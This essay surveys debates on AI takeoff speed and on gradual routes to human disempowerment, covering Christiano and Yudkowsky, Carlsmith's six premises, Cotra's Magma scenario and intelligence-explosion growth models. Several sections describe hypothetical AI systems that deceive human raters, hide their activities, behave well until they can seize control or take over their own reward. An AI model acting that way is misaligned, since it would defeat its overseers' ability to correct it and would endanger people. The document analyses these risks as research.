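Human evolution is an awkward case for Christiano's gradual view. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that the steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first step changed little, but the second produced a species that took over the planet. The post also converts the timescales, in an admittedly forced comparison. If 500 million years of animal evolution correspond to the history of AI since 1955, the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year, which is too short for a four-year doubling.

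Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or building up culture, so simple changes could still make them much better at these things. AI developers do aim for usefulness, so they should find such changes early and improve their systems in smaller steps. *Astral Codex Ten* compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. Sales leap when the company opens one, but few companies would have waited so long to do so.

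Yudkowsky answered that evolution didn't select humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected them for chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also build reactors. He inferred that a small change to a design that works in a few domains can produce one that works in very many. He granted that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim at generality. But he thought Christiano's view required a very particular kind of AI to come first, one general enough to double the world economy but not to build a better AI, and then required that nobody find anything better for four years.

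The argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reply, depends on whether simple changes really would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and whether AI developers will keep making every simple but powerful change available to them. If developers overlook one for years, a jump is possible even though they are aiming at usefulness. Human evolution is thus good evidence that the space of possible minds contains large jumps, but much weaker evidence that well-funded companies looking for improvements will miss one until late. *Astral Codex Ten* ended up thinking that the example should carry little weight.

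### Critical thresholds

Christiano answered the argument that self-improvement works like a nuclear pile by saying that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. He expected that at some point people and AI together would make progress twice as fast as people alone. The next doubling of speed might take six months, and the one after that three months. He expected AI to overtake human researchers as the main source of progress when it is roughly as fast as they are. AI would then be doubling in ability about once a year, and he saw no reason for it to go straight from contributing little to doubling every ten seconds.

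Yudkowsky said simple models of feedback do not behave like that, and pointed again to the difference between a pile just below the threshold and one just above it. He accepted that AI would go through a mediocre stage but doubted it would last. Humans went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to barely being able to build AI within about 10,000 years, a very short time in evolutionary terms, and he thought the corresponding stage for AI might last a month, or an hour.

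Growth can still be slow just above a threshold, as it was in Fermi's reactor, so a threshold alone doesn't determine how fast takeoff will be. How much warning people get depends on how long each round of improvement takes and how quickly AI moves from just above the threshold to far above it. Christiano was in effect estimating both from the current speed of research, while Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure that speed meaningfully.

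### A missing insight and the last human step

A sudden takeoff could also come from one key idea that turns a nearly useless system into a general intelligence. Christiano thought such jumps were historically uncommon, especially in AI, and asked for examples. Yudkowsky offered nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, AlphaFold 2, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. He said AlphaGo added little to existing techniques yet broke the trend in playing strength. An earlier system may contain 95% of a later system's ideas but have almost none of its effect. For example, nobody had launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth of the transactions.

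Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump, which he put at a few years of progress, to a change in who was working on the problem. Individual programmers and small teams had built the best Go programs until a large laboratory took over. He argued that such easy gains disappear once many companies spend heavily on the same thing, and he expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars, with revenues probably in the trillions as well. Yudkowsky called this scenario "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He also argued that the investment might miss the work that leads to the first dangerous AI. The Wright brothers' aircraft came from a tiny part of the transport research of its time, and the first dangerous AI could similarly be a strange prototype on the margins of a well-funded field. He later allowed that it might instead come from an area where many companies were already investing heavily.

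AI companies have since committed to spending on the scale Christiano described, though their revenues remain far smaller. They have spent most of the money on the kind of system they sell, which makes an overlooked prototype less likely than it seemed in 2021.

Full automation could also cause a sudden jump. While people still do part of a job, they may hold up the rest, so removing the last human step could suddenly speed up progress. Christiano thought that by then people would only be improving the results modestly, so leaving them out would change little. Yudkowsky considered the point largely irrelevant to his own view, but said that neither the replacement of horses by cars nor the loss of human supremacy at Go had followed that pattern. Christiano did concede that takeoff could be sudden if people refused for years to let AI speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability,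 and then suddenly changed their minds.

### Could growth stay near 5% until the end?

Yudkowsky rejected Christiano's description of sudden takeoff as growth that goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. He expected growth to stay at about 5% until "everybody falls over dead", with no period of enormous growth that people would live to measure. (Christiano pointed out that the recent rate was closer to 3–4%.)

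Regulation is one of Yudkowsky's reasons. He thought law and habit block many improvements until an AI is powerful enough to ignore both. A company might have the technology for a true self-driving car and still be waiting for approval when a more advanced version of the same technology killed everyone. Similarly, researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour would hardly bring it to patients any sooner.

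Concealment by AI systems could also keep people from noticing that powerful AI is approaching. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. Its ability to hide may therefore improve gradually while its behaviour changes suddenly.

Christiano thought it unlikely that every government would block growth, because there is plenty of room to build more factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and data centres, and some countries would want them. He also expected deployment delays to shrink as AI improves. He reasoned that today's AI spreads slowly and very powerful AI would spread fast, so AI of intermediate capability should spread at an intermediate speed.

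Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet and did not find one. Christiano predicted that coding assistants would start out poor, improve gradually, and greatly speed up programming well before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if they stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Coding assistants have since improved much as Christiano described, but Yudkowsky's view did not rule this out. He did say that economic growth of 10% a year, clearly caused by widespread AI, would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. It is much harder to say what evidence would support Yudkowsky's own view before the catastrophe itself.

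### What past technologies show

AI Impacts tested both sides' appeals to history. Its study of economic doublings found only two apparent exceptions to Christiano's pattern. The study used estimates of world output from Wikipedia, most of them compiled by the economist J. Bradford DeLong. The older exception, the doubling between 10,000 and 4000 BC, is the less certain. The few earlier data points suggest a growth rate at which output would have taken about 45,000 years to double, so AI Impacts thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that output had already doubled within 24,000 years.

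A third case came close. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. It had, however, doubled during an earlier 1,200-year period. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in particular technologies. The researchers collected cases that people suspected of being abrupt, found historical data, extended the earlier trend and counted how many years early each advance had come. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point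 to fall well outside it.

| Among the 38 trends | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends with a jump of at least 10 years | 20 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 100 years | 15 |
| Trends with a large and robust jump | 12 |
| Separate events behind the large and robust jumps | 10 |

Almost a third of the trends contained a large, robust jump, but the researchers had chosen trends likely to contain one, so this is a loose upper limit for technology in general. Averaged over the years covered, such jumps occurred about once per thousand years in each trend. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that about 4 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. The two AI trends in the investigation contained no jump of more than ten years. One was the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in image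 recognition, including the 2012 result from AlexNet, the neural network that helped start the deep learning boom. The researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare AlexNet with.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events, several of which support Yudkowsky's view. Aircraft had been getting faster for years before 1919, but none could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. When one finally could, the record speed for crossing it rose about fourfold at once. Smooth progress in aircraft thus led to an abrupt change in what people could do with them. Someone watching the trends in speed and range could have predicted such a jump, as Grace notes of the first intercontinental missiles.

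The size of other jumps depends on how one draws the trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing steadily. If growth was already accelerating, as it seems to have been for warships, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic modern case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* attributes this mainly to the move from chemical to nuclear energy, which naturally differ greatly in scale, with nothing in between. The chain reaction does not explain the jump, because older explosives used chain reactions too. The post finds no obvious counterpart in AI to the change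 of energy source. Explosive power per dollar also rose far less than power per weight. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that during the war, and probably for several years afterwards, atomic bombs cost about as much to make as conventional explosives of the same total power.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a reason to expect large jumps to be rare in fields where people are already working hard on improvement. Progress in these fields depends on solving many smaller problems. If all of them must be solved, the remaining problems still limit progress after a breakthrough on one. If solutions can substitute for one another, total progress is the sum of many partly independent gains, which tends to be smooth.

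These precedents justify starting from a low probability of a jump in AI ability, and they shift the burden of proof onto anyone who expects one in a particular year. They are much weaker evidence about recursive self-improvement, because no ship, bridge or explosive designed its successor. The record of economic growth has a similar weakness, because one of its two exceptions coincides with the beginning of farming, which is among the few changes in history as large as the one both sides expect from AI.

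### Is economic growth the right thing to watch?

Kokotajlo objected to using economic growth to measure takeoff. Faster growth and the point of no return are both effects of more capable AI, but they may require different AI abilities and take different lengths of time to follow. There is therefore no strong reason to expect them at the same time, and Kokotajlo thought the point of no return would probably come first.

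AI could become dangerous before it speeds up economic growth. Speeding up the whole economy means automating a great many jobs, which requires AI that is cheaper than people, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day could already control a political faction. Growth also takes time because companies have to design products, test them and build factories first, whereas power can be seized quickly, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival powers might also keep their best AI off the market, or AI persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that governments could no longer deal with the risks from AI.

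Kokotajlo's historical parallel is European colonialism. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to reverse it. But world growth did not pick up noticeably until around 1850. In a comment on the essay, Barnett added that technologies such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo may reduce output at first, because reorganising an economy around them is expensive.

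According to Kokotajlo, Christiano was not persuaded and replied that AI products take far less time to develop than earlier technologies did, so companies could deploy them and speed up growth in the months or years before much better versions arrived. Christiano also objected to the colonial comparison. Kokotajlo called his own arguments inconclusive and accepted that growth might rise years before the point of no return. Kokotajlo's objection means that ordinary growth figures are poor evidence of safety, though it does not make a sudden takeoff more likely.

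### Services instead of a single agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, questioned the assumption that advanced AI would be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he expected "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do a specific task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, within a fixed time and budget. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection as a whole could learn to do any intellectual work, including AI research, without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own.

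Drexler accepted that automated research could make AI improve faster and faster. But in his view, the feedback would run through many tools, laboratories and companies, which gives people more places to inspect the work and direct it. In the accounts of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, the system that improves also has the dangerous goals, whereas Drexler separated the improvement process from any agent with such goals. He also thought highly capable AI services would help people defend themselves against an agent built later, which would face a world that already had comparable technology.

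People might not be content with limited services. A customer who has to split a project into tasks, check each result and pass it on may prefer one system that handles the whole project, and a company that offers such a system may win the business. Drexler was right that developers could offer very capable AI as a service for particular tasks, but a single general model now performs many of those tasks, and companies sell the same models as agents. Whether AI is divided into separate services, as he hoped, therefore depends less on what the technology requires than on how much work customers choose to hand over at once.

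## How could ordinary deployment lead to catastrophe without a sudden jump?

If takeoff is gradual, companies will sell increasingly capable AI for years before anyone builds a superintelligence. Several writers have described how customers, managers and governments could still lose control of the world for good, just by using that AI. The writers disagree about when the loss becomes permanent and whether it requires an AI that seeks power.

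### A firm that hands over its decisions

Suppose a furniture maker takes in £100 million a year, spends £95 million and keeps £5 million. It lets an AI system do its purchasing, which saves £3 million a year. The buyers check every order at first but rarely find a mistake, so after a year they check only a sample. The firm then lets the system decide whom to hire, which saves another £3 million. Later, the directors notice that the system's plans for products and investment work out better than their own, so they start approving these plans with little discussion, and the firm saves £3 million more.

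Competitors do the same and cut their prices, so each round also takes £3 million off the firm's revenue. After all three rounds, it still makes a profit of £5 million. If it had refused from the start, it would have made £2 million after the first round and lost £1 million after the second, so each handover was sensible. But reversing all three would raise costs by £9 million a year and turn the profit into a loss of £4 million. The firm would also struggle to find staff, because its buyers and managers have left and few young people have trained for jobs they expected AI to take.

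*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts both pressures across the economy. Firms that insist on close human oversight would fall behind, and people would stop investing in skills well before AI replaced them.

A single firm could still stop delegating work to AI if it accepted the loss, or if a government made its competitors stop too. This becomes much harder once the whole economy relies on AI. Christiano, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), compared mass delegation to hiring 100 billion employees who are collectively much more powerful than humanity. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop them from changing course. Dependence would be a problem even if every AI system were obedient, but the systems would resist only if they had aims of their own.

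### Getting what people can measure

In the first part of Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI systems need not seek power. They are just very good at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly. Trial and error can find a message that persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but it is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Similarly, a police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it.

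Organisations already favour measurable goals, and Christiano expected machine learning to make this much worse by searching through far more strategies than people could. Companies that maximise profit would eventually manipulate customers and capture regulators. Their investors would try to use the profits to change the world, but advisers would merely manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded.

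For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. In Christiano's account, they lose control when this work becomes too complicated for human reasoning and they have to automate it as well. The systems that fix the measures then pursue measurable goals themselves. Christiano expected no clear moment when everyone would agree that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer.

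### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a similar loss of control among competing companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his scenario, software firms sell an assistant that can do most of a manager's job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin trading mainly with one another, in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

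In one scenario, automated companies make goods so cheap that regulators cannot easily show harm to consumers. The companies stop using banks because human-run banks are too slow, which leaves auditors without the records they need. By the time people agree that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies then use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

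People have lost control once they cannot live without the web of automated companies and it can supply itself. Critch tells several versions of the story to show that the details matter little. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and keep working with the companies. Governments then demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business, and stricter countries relax theirs or lose influence. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. Retraining or shutting down one AI system would not stop the process, because competition would reward another for taking its place.

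The process could also be quick. In another version, automated trading organisations have deals with almost every major company by day 150 and are covering the Earth with factories in the second year. So even if many competitors deploy AI broadly, people may not have much time.

It is less clear why competition alone would lead to extinction. A fully automated firm that did what its shareholders wanted could be as efficient as any other and still spend its profits on people. The companies in Critch's story don't do this, because their real objectives lie in opaque parameters that training tuned for productivity. No single system is at fault, but the systems are still misaligned. If they were aligned, the remaining dangers would be damage that no individual owner has enough reason to prevent, such as pollution, and harm to people who own nothing.

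### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its user's wishes would not be enough to prevent catastrophe. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot work without people. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work, most people lose the income that gave companies a reason to serve them.

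States face a similar change. They need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, and soldiers or police can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and can be less accountable to them. A state that taxed AI companies and used automated police would need its citizens even less. Culture could drift too. Harmful ideas have always needed human communities to survive in order to spread, but AI systems could spread them without that limit.

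If the state taxed AI and shared out the money, it would replace people's lost income but also make them depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect the three institutions to weaken one another's protections. People lose control when their work, taxes and cooperation no longer give them any leverage, even if elections continue and nobody attempts a coup.

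People might stay rich but lose influence, or they might be unable to afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses outbid them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the second outcome from widespread use of AI, through the loss of paid work, to people being unable to meet their basic needs. Most protection would then have to come after developers have built the systems, from how society uses them and whether it provides for people.

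This account explains the loss of bargaining power better than it explains why the loss must be permanent. Pensioners and children also have little economic leverage, but other people still look after them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that those people are still necessary, and that nobody has yet seen institutions that need no people.

### Systems that behave well until they can win

The second part of *What failure looks like* describes AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that seeks influence will score well because good performance leads to more responsibility. If developers favour systems that seem honest and helpful, seeming honest and helpful becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he thought it very plausible that it would by default.

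These systems make themselves useful for years. A few fail openly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. Eventually society depends on so many automated systems that it could not recover if they failed together. Christiano thought the failure would probably come during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack. Some systems malfunction in the unfamiliar conditions and disrupt others. Systems that had cooperated only because it benefited them now have more to gain by taking control. The collapse is sudden even though the capabilities grew gradually. It could also be quiet, as when military leaders give an order and find that nobody carries it out.

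In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra describes how an imaginary company, Magma, could produce such a system. Magma trains a model called Alex on many kinds of tasks, using human ratings of its work. Cotra assumes that this method can produce an AI scientist, that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, and that they take only basic precautions against an AI takeover. Cotra thinks a takeover is more likely than not if all three assumptions hold.

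Alex, the AI model in Cotra's scenario, knows that it is being trained and understands the people who rate it. Honesty usually earns a good rating, but not when the raters are mistaken or would prefer a flattering answer. Training therefore rewards Alex for appearing honest while deceiving the raters when that earns a higher rating, which Cotra calls "playing the training game". Better raters and tougher tests make cheating harder, but they also teach Alex to judge more carefully when it can cheat without being caught.

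Magma tests Alex on its own servers, finds it safe, and then connects hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to the internet to do research. The copies improve chips, software and their own successors so quickly that Magma's staff can no longer judge the copies' individual decisions and can only reward broad results, such as higher profits. Alex can then get more reward by seizing control of the rewards than by pleasing its supervisors. A system with some other goal would also have reason to take over, since people might interfere with it. If Magma catches an early attempt and punishes it, Alex may learn to wait for a better chance.

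In Cotra's scenario, the company Magma loses control of its AI model, Alex, after deploying it, so Alex doesn't have to break out of its test environment. But the takeoff is not gradual. Cotra assumed that Alex would pack decades of innovation into months in a world that earlier AI had barely changed, and called this a simplification rather than the most likely course. She expected companies to keep training and improving many specialised models over years of use. That would give them more chances to discover the problem, but it would also make it harder to tell when testing had ended and deployment had begun.

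### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the worry into a chain of claims and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier claims were true. The claims are about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

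| Claim, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
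| This permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith estimated the risk at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. These figures were rough, and putting low and high guesses into the same chain of six claims gave results from about 1% to about 40%. Carlsmith also noted that a catastrophe could happen without all six claims being true. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to treating safety as merely avoiding a disaster, when people need to reach a state in which disaster is extremely unlikely. This framing may make the estimate too low. In 2024, Critch gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that led to extinction.

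The third and fourth claims concern deployment because a technology that is hard to make safe may hurt no one if people don't use it. If engineers could not build planes that stayed in the air, people would mostly not fly. Developers also have commercial reasons to be cautious. The 737 MAX crashes, for example, cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Anyone arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe therefore has to explain why people would deploy a dangerous system.

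Carlsmith argues that dangerous systems would be deployed mainly because they will be useful and will behave well in tests. A system that wants to be deployed has a further reason to behave well until it is. By analogy, if scientists bred chimpanzees cleverer than people and kept them in a laboratory, where they designed vaccines in return for food, many people would want to use them during a pandemic despite the risk. Politicians or companies that refused the chimpanzees' help would lose to those that accepted it. As more developers become able to build such AI, the decision to deploy it also passes to the least careful of them, who may gain most of the profit while everyone else bears most of the risk.

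Carlsmith's argument does not need AI to improve suddenly, or one project to pull far ahead. In his fourth claim, AI systems do enormous damage. In his fifth, attempts to contain them fail and humanity permanently loses control. Carlsmith gave the fifth claim a 40% probability, which leaves a 60% chance that humanity avoids permanent disempowerment by 2070 even after damage on that scale.

### Would people notice and correct course?

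A slow process gives people many chances to interrupt it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that worsens the danger but omitting feedback that would limit it. Jedlička criticises a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for the same reason. In that scenario, manipulation, surveillance, security failures and economic disruption weaken society until a shock causes collapse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and contest it, so a society would be unlikely to slide towards disaster without serious opposition.

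Christiano has also been fairly optimistic. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he mentions several "saving throws", or ways things could turn out well even after one safeguard has failed. Carlsmith notes that accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power, and that people have largely refused to clone humans despite the possible benefits.

These scenarios include opposition. Christiano imagined popular movements for reform and some countries slowing down, but he thought those countries would fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet emissions continued because most of the harm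 fell on people other than those who caused them. Developers may also notice a fault and fail to fix it. If they penalise an AI system for lying, it may stop lying or may only stop telling lies they can detect.

These replies depend heavily on competition between countries, so an effective international agreement would weaken them. They also show only that correction might fail. Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt a smooth slide into powerlessness, but not a reason to expect safety. He expects fear of advanced AI to cause upheavals of its own, possibly before the technology arrives.

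### Would AI systems check one another?

In a gradual takeoff, a dangerous AI system would face others of similar ability. Defenders could use AI to find security flaws, trace stolen money and watch for suspicious behaviour. Carlsmith expected defences to be much better by then than they were in 2021, so a system that could have defeated the 2021 defences might fail against the newer ones.

This protection works only if the defending systems don't share the attacker's fault. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that similar AI agents can all confidently make the same mistake, which anyone monitoring them would see as agreement. A company that uses one language model to check another may therefore get much less protection than it expects. Christiano similarly argued that once AI systems can outthink people, other AI systems must watch them, and training could make the watchers seek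 influence too.

Competition between AI systems also may not protect people. Carlsmith notes that no single person rules the world, but chimpanzees have almost no say in what happens to them. If misaligned systems did most of the world's research and production, they could leave humanity powerless even while competing fiercely with one another. Competition protects people best if some of the strongest systems are reliably aligned with human interests, and if making them reliable does not leave them much weaker than the rest.

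### Different warning signs

In a sudden takeoff, most of the evidence would be inside one developer, where AI might sharply speed up research or deceive the people testing it. In the deployment scenarios, signs would appear in public, often over several years, but many of those signs would look like success.

| Scenario | What people might see first | Why they might not act |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeoff | Very fast progress inside one project | Outsiders don't know, and there is little time |
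| *What failure looks like*, first part | Official measures improve while people feel that something is wrong | Most people are getting richer |
| *What failure looks like*, second part | Isolated frauds or refusals by automated systems | People fix each case and expect no larger failure |
| Production web | Companies without human staff that trade mostly with one another | Goods are cheap and nobody can prove harm |
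| Cotra | Attempts to cheat in training, then very fast research | Later versions appear to have improved |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Human labour earns a falling share of income, and AI makes more decisions | Total income and even wages may rise for a time |

Small incidents are useful evidence, but their absence is hard to interpret. Fewer incidents could mean that developers have solved the problem, or that more capable systems have become better at avoiding detection. Christiano thought that people who dealt promptly with small failures might never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to spend heavily on prevention.

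Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that would work even if no AI system misbehaved, such as how much money AI spends without supervision, what fraction of major company decisions it makes, and how much of what people read or watch it produces. Wages alone would be a poor guide, because in their simple model, wages rise during early automation and collapse before it is complete. Low figures on all the proposed measures would suggest that gradual disempowerment had not gone far, but would provide very little evidence about the risk of a sudden takeoff.

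## Could automated AI research set off an intelligence explosion?

I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom expected that AI capable of doing AI research would improve itself faster and faster, but they had almost no data on how much research each improvement would take. Economists and AI researchers have since built growth models and begun to fit them to data on past progress in AI software. In these models an explosion is possible but far from certain, and the outcome depends on a few quantities that nobody has measured well.

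### From better software to more researchers

An AI system's software is everything apart from the chips: the network design, the training methods, the data and the programs around the model. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what happens once AI can do all the work of improving this software. A company starts by running many copies of its best model as researchers. If they find a way to run an equally good model on half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, who find the next improvement sooner. If they find a more efficient way to train, the same chips can produce a more capable model. In both cases, the improved model is then used to develop its successor.

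If this loop makes AI dramatically more capable without new hardware, Eth and Davidson call the result a software intelligence explosion. It could happen quickly because a company can deploy better software almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

Automation would also greatly increase the number of researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and the paper's range is 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more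 to run than today's models. Many copies of one model might also have fewer different ideas than the same number of people. But the leading companies employ only thousands of researchers, so even far fewer than 20 million would be an enormous increase.

### When does each doubling come faster than the last?

More researchers make progress faster, but improvements get harder to find. The balance depends on *r*, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research on it doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative research makes software four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, cumulative research has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

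In general, efficiency doubles when cumulative research grows by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But if AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient also runs twice as many researchers, who do a given amount of work in half the time. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the following ones go like this:

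| *r* | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | About 510 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | Just under 20 months |

At *r* = 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, an endless series of doublings would take 6 / (1 − 0.707), or about 20 months. Real software would reach some limit before then, so this total only illustrates how quickly the later doublings would follow one another.

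An *r* below 1 rules out lasting acceleration but not a burst of progress. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and automation suddenly makes research ten times as fast. A doubling of software efficiency that would have taken five months now takes half a month, and the next three take one, two and four months. Software is then 16 times as efficient after seven and a half months. The next doubling takes eight months, which is slower than the pace before automation.

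### Is r above 1?

Eth and Davidson compared how fast software had improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the number of researchers had grown. If software efficiency grows by a larger percentage each year than research effort does, *r* is above 1. They concluded that *r* is probably above 1, and that the first AI able to do all AI research might produce far better systems within months.

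Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, rely on later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% ranges of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last range lies entirely above 1, the threshold for acceleration, so the estimates favour acceleration but do not establish it.

To turn the estimates into a forecast, Chan and colleagues use the equation

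d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

*A* is software quality and *E* is research effort. *λ* describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once, and *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the percentage growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). Progress accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*, which means *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1. When *λ* is 1, this gives the same doubling rule as before.

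Averaging the central estimates gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress will be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

A *λ* of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains that *λ* is at most 1 in the usual economic model, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Setting *λ* to 1 while keeping *r* the same would delay the tenfold speed-up from 17 months to about 23. The forecast is much more sensitive to *r*, since a value slightly below 1 removes the acceleration.

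The historical estimates of *r* could be wrong in either direction. Companies were adding chips rapidly in the years the estimates cover, and some of what looks like software progress may have depended on those chips, which would make the estimates too high for a loop on fixed hardware. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research effort by counting authors on published papers.

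### A quick takeoff without any jumps

The calculations with *r* begin after AI has taken over AI research. Davidson's 2023 model covers the years leading up to that, when AI does some of the work and companies are still buying more chips. Davidson assumes that AI's abilities depend on effective compute, meaning the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Training AI that could do 100% of cognitive tasks takes more effective compute than training AI that could do 20% of them, and the length of the takeoff is this gap divided by the yearly growth of effective compute.

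*Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of Davidson's study, counts AI as able to do a task only if organisations could fit it into the work within a year and doing so would be profitable. A slide presentation of the model, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, works through three cases.

| Case | Gap in effective compute | Growth per year | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
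| Aggressive | 10-fold | 100-fold | About 0.5 years |
| Median | About 3,000-fold | About 20-fold | About 3 years |
| Conservative | 100 million-fold | About 3-fold | About 16 years |

In the three cases, the gap is 1, 3.5 and 8 orders of magnitude wide. It might be small because intelligence differs so much between animals with larger and smaller brains, and because it is hard to automate just a fifth of a job. But it might be large because the economy contains an enormous variety of tasks, and AI suits some far better than others.

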